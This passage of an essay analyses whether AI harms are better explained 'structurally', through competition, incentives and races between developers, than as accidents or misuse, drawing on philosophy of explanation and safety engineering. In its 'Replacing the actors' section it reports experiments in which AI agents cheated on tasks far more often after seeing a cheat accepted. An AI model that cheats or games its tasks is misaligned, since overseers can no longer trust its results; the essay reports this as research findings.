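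The method also covers commercial pressure. Leveson draws on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort gradually moves organisations towards the limit of safe operation. Each small saving looks harmless because the remaining safeguards still work. This pressure is very close to an antecedent structural cause, and Rasmussen described it 22 years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay.

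The structural framing adds little to a good accident investigation when the harm occurs inside one company or one regulated industry. The NTSB's report on Uber already covered the company's safety culture and Arizona's oversight. In such cases, the framing is mainly useful as a reminder to AI researchers of what safety engineers know.

The structural framing adds more when nobody is in charge of all the actors. System safety covers conflicts between controllers, such as the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, when an air-traffic controller told one crew to descend while the aircraft's warning system issued an instruction to climb. Aviation authorities could then decide which instruction takes priority. No authority can do this for two nuclear powers. Each might have excellent control of its own forces and still frighten the other into putting weapons on alert, so a separate safety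 investigation of each could find nothing wrong.

### The fox that ate the rabbit

Philosophers have asked more generally when a broad explanation is better than a detailed one. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel, whose grading example appeared earlier, discusses a rabbit eaten by a fox. A detailed explanation would describe how the rabbit came within reach of a particular fox at a particular moment, while a broader one is that there were a lot of foxes.

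The detailed account explains why this fox ate the rabbit instead of another fox, but not very well why the rabbit was eaten instead of surviving, because in a field full of foxes a rabbit that escapes one will probably meet another. Garfinkel concludes that the two accounts explain different things. The choice between them depends on the contrast we have in mind, and anyone who wants rabbits to survive cares about whether the rabbit is eaten, not which fox eats it. The example with ten developers worked the same way.

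One objection is that the broad account may depend on details it leaves out. If foxes keep to their own territories and only one hunts near this burrow, the total number of foxes explains little, and removing that one fox could save the rabbit for some time. Similarly, the number of AI developers explains little until we know whether a second company could soon build what the first gave up.

*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) rejects the assumption, which it attributes to the social theorist Jon Elster, that a more detailed explanation is always better. Jackson and Pettit developed the idea of a programme explanation. Suppose boiling water cracks a sealed glass flask. The detailed explanation is that particular molecules struck a particular part of the glass hard enough to break it. The water's temperature made it practically certain that some molecules or other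 would do this, although the temperature itself did not strike the glass. Jackson and Pettit compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures a result without being one of the physical events that produce it.

Someone who knows only which molecules broke the flask might think it would have survived if those few had moved differently. Someone who knows the temperature can see that others would probably have broken it. The programme explanation gives less detail than the molecular one about what happened, but more information about what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, on a structural account of a race, competition made it likely that one company or another would release an unsafe model.

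*A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* objects that Jackson and Pettit's account doesn't treat the underlying problem, how the social sciences can have a legitimate place alongside physics, in an importantly new way. One could still ask whether the water's temperature causes anything if its molecules alone break the flask. That question matters less to someone trying to prevent harm, because cooling the water would save the flask on any view of causation.

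The comparison raises another problem for structural risk, because temperature is an unusually reliable cause. If ten companies face the same competition and three release unsafe models, competition may well have made those releases more likely, but it did not ensure that any particular company would release one, so we still need to know what was different about those three.

### How broad should an explanation be?

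If leaving out detail can improve an explanation, we need a reason to stop before we have left out everything useful. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, raises this problem for James Woodward's interventionism, a widely used theory of causal explanation. On this theory, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Franklin-Hall argues that the theory in its present form either gives us no reason to prefer broad explanations to detailed ones or leads us to choose explanations that are too broad.

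Structural explanations of AI risk can be too general to explain much. "The developers had an incentive to take the risk" would fit almost any release, whether they feared a rival, wanted a bonus or hoped to cure a disease. "They feared that a rival would release a similar model within three months" is much better, because we can work out from it what to change and what evidence would show that the explanation is wrong.

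Game theory raises a related difficulty. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both firms end up hurrying, whichever moves first and whatever their executives say to each other. This kind of explanation gives the outcome but leaves out the events that led to it. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* argues that we need principled reasons to prefer such an explanation to one with more causal detail. A good reason would be that many different sequences of events lead to the same outcome. That is true of the game by construction, but we have to find out whether it is true of real companies.

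### Lisa, Larry and the missing bus

Haslanger explains structure with a dog treat inside a ball. If someone throws the ball and it rolls into a gully, the easiest way to explain where the treat ended up is to explain where the ball went. The explanation would hold for a different treat, a stronger wind or a slightly higher throw. According to Sterken, the example is meant to show that such an explanation is simpler and more stable, makes it easier to see how to intervene, and leads to useful further questions, such as whether the treat should be in a ball at all.

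Haslanger's main social example is a couple, Lisa and Larry, who have equal talent and no prejudice about who should look after children. They have a baby but can't afford decent childcare, and women where they live earn on average 75% of what men earn. If Larry earns $40,000 and Lisa $30,000, the family loses less when Lisa stops working. Other couples make the same calculation, and employers come to expect that women will leave:

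women's lower pay → (+) women leaving work → (+) employers' doubts about hiring women → (+) women's lower pay

Lisa's decision explains why she left her job on a certain day, but not why so many women with different personalities and upbringings make the same decision. Telling each of them to value her career more would achieve little, but affordable childcare would change the options for all of them.

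Haslanger says that we explain what a person does by explaining the larger whole that the person is part of. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, objects that everyone is part of many wholes, most of which explain nothing. Ross uses Haslanger's example of Jason, who loses his factory job because the city cancels the only early bus. Jason is also part of a family, a church and the population of the Earth, but these don't explain why he lost his job. Another of Haslanger's examples, a treat inside a ball, raises a further problem. Nobody can move the ball without moving the treat at the same moment, so neither one's position causes the other's in the ordinary sense.

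Ross keeps another part of Haslanger's account, the idea that structure constrains people. In an example from Dretske, pressing a switch lights a lamp or rings a bell, depending on the wiring. The switch determines when something happens, while the wiring is what Ross calls a causal constraint. Such a constraint limits the possible outcomes, usually lies outside the process it limits, changes slowly, and guides an event without setting it off.

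This version lets us judge how structural a case is. If no bus runs, Jason's wishes make no difference, but if one runs and he stays in bed, his choice explains the loss of his job. Most AI developers are somewhere in between, because they can delay a release but would lose something by doing so. The structure explains more when they have more to lose by delaying.

*Social structural explanation*, a review of the debate, separates structural explanations that depend on psychology from those that do not. Garfinkel's teacher will give only one A whatever the students believe, but in a race between AI companies, the pressure to hurry comes largely from what each company expects its rivals to do. That pressure may therefore change much faster than the word "structure" suggests, for example if the companies find a way to convince one another that they have slowed down.

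### Replacing the actors

Under Google DeepMind's definition, the test is whether the harm would have happened if one actor had behaved differently. The philosophy suggests a slightly different test, which is to put other people in that actor's position and see what they do. If most of them cause the same harm, the position explains a lot, but if they behave very differently, their own choices and habits explain more.

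Vaid's experiments with AI agents come closest to doing this. Agents were far more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat accepted, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The harm persisted when one session of a model was replaced with another session of the same model, but not when the model itself was replaced. Both the situation and the agent mattered, as in the example with commercial pressure and careless managers.

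Real organisations are harder to compare. Uber caught 18 other operators using their phones, so the inattentive operator in Tempe was far from the only one. But Waymo, in the same industry, was more cautious than Uber, which seems to count against a structural explanation. A defender of that explanation could answer that Waymo's position was different, because it was ahead and Uber's new chief executive was considering closing its self-driving project.

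That answer may be right, but someone could always give it. The more precisely we describe a company's position, the fewer other companies share it, and once none do, the test can no longer fail. Researchers would need to decide which features of the position matter, such as the size of a company's lead or the money it has left, before looking at how the companies behaved.

### Predictions that could fail

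The structural framing explains more than the accident and misuse framings if it leads us to expect something they don't. If AI harms are mainly accidents in the narrow sense, they should become rarer as engineers gain skill and better tools. If they are mainly misuse, they should depend on how many people want to cause harm and how capable those people are. If incentives matter most, companies should test less when a close competitor is about to release a product, even if their engineers know as much as before, and test more once the competitor drops out or a rule binds both.

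Researchers could check the race explanation against release dates and records of how long each company tested its models. Suppose companies usually test for ten weeks, but only for six when a rival has announced a competing model. Incompetence would be a poor explanation for that gap, since a rival's announcement is unlikely to make engineers less competent. If there were no gap, the race explanation would be much weaker. Even if there were one, researchers would still need to show that rushed testing leads to more harm.

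The evidence so far is thin. Participants in the experiment chose less safe development after falling behind, which fits the prediction, but that finding was exploratory. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax safeguards in response to a rival, which shows that the company expects competitive pressure. The structural account also makes a distinctive prediction about whether people could lose influence even if AI systems are loyal to them, the question that divided Critch and Christiano, but nobody can test it yet.

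Looking backwards from disasters is less useful. Krueger writes that misaligned incentives are "almost certainly at play" when a reckless release ends badly, and an investigator who looks for a deadline or a rival will usually find one. But if 90% of AI projects have tight deadlines, finding one in nine out of ten failed projects is no evidence that deadlines cause failures. To learn whether they do, we have to look at the projects that went well too.

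### Choosing a remedy

The framing can also be useful by changing what people do. David Johnston, another reader of Krueger's post, observed that a solution to the alignment problem seems to address accidents but not structural risk. For structural risk, he thought it more important to find out which actions are dangerous and stop people from taking them than to find new ways to make AI do impressive things. This would shift effort from building better systems to testing and enforcement.

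Krueger goes further, and thinks it would be much easier for the world to agree never to build AGI than to agree to wait until someone can build it safely. Byrnes thought the world might be able to delay AGI, but not forever. If he is right, people will eventually need a technical method for building it safely, however well they coordinate. So the structural framing gives a reason to put more effort into coordination, but it doesn't make alignment research unnecessary.

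Haslanger argues that a structural explanation makes it easier to see where to intervene, but Ross notes that structures are relatively fixed. A structural cause may therefore be very hard to change even if it is easy to identify. We should compare remedies by what they would achieve multiplied by their chance of success.

In the example with ten developers, persuading one to give up its project lowered the risk by 2.7 percentage points, while a shared standard lowered it by 49. Suppose a group of campaigners has a 50% chance of persuading one developer. With the same effort, working on the standard is better if its chance of success is above

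0.5 × 2.7 / 49 ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. This strongly favours the standard, but only if there is time. If a dangerous release is six months away and a standard would take five years, the chance that the standard prevents it is practically zero, and the campaigners should talk to the developer.

A structural explanation can also lead to a remedy that is more ambitious than necessary. A single police department could correct the loop in predictive policing by filtering its own records. In Walkerton, residents would have been warned earlier if laboratories had been required to report contamination directly to the health authorities, even with the same dishonest manager and small budget.

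### Does it fit everything?

Critics can fairly complain that a structural account can be given for any harm, since every harm has some incentive behind it. This is less of a problem if structure is only a perspective, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe first proposed. A perspective that applies to every harm can still be useful if structure matters more in some cases than in others.

The structural framing offers few quantities to measure. They include the gain of a feedback loop (where researchers can measure it), the share of people in the same position who cause harm, and the change in a company's testing time when a rival appears. Without some measurement of this kind, Clarke's list of malice, incompetence and incentives explains as much in plainer words, and it reminds people to look for all three.

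### Who is still responsible?

Shah worries that calling a risk "structural" sounds as if nobody did wrong. The same problem arose in the debate about the outbreak of war in 1914, where blaming the railway timetables excused the politicians. Companies have an obvious interest in such an excuse, because if every developer says its rivals left it no choice, the public has nobody to hold to account.

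Explaining why people did something doesn't by itself excuse them. Haslanger points out that Lisa, as an individual, could have behaved otherwise, even though her position left her few real options. Courts don't automatically accept common practice as an excuse either. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the owner's two tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

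How hard it is to act well still matters. It would be unreasonable to blame Jason for missing work when no bus runs, and somewhat unfair to blame a small company for not making a sacrifice that would bankrupt it and protect nobody. But Ross notes that structure constrains people most clearly when they can't change it themselves. Jason can't restore the bus route, whereas a large AI company can lobby for or against the rules that will bind it and its rivals.

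In the two-firm game, each firm loses if it alone is careful, so each has some excuse for hurrying. Neither has the same excuse for opposing the penalty that would make care the better choice for both.
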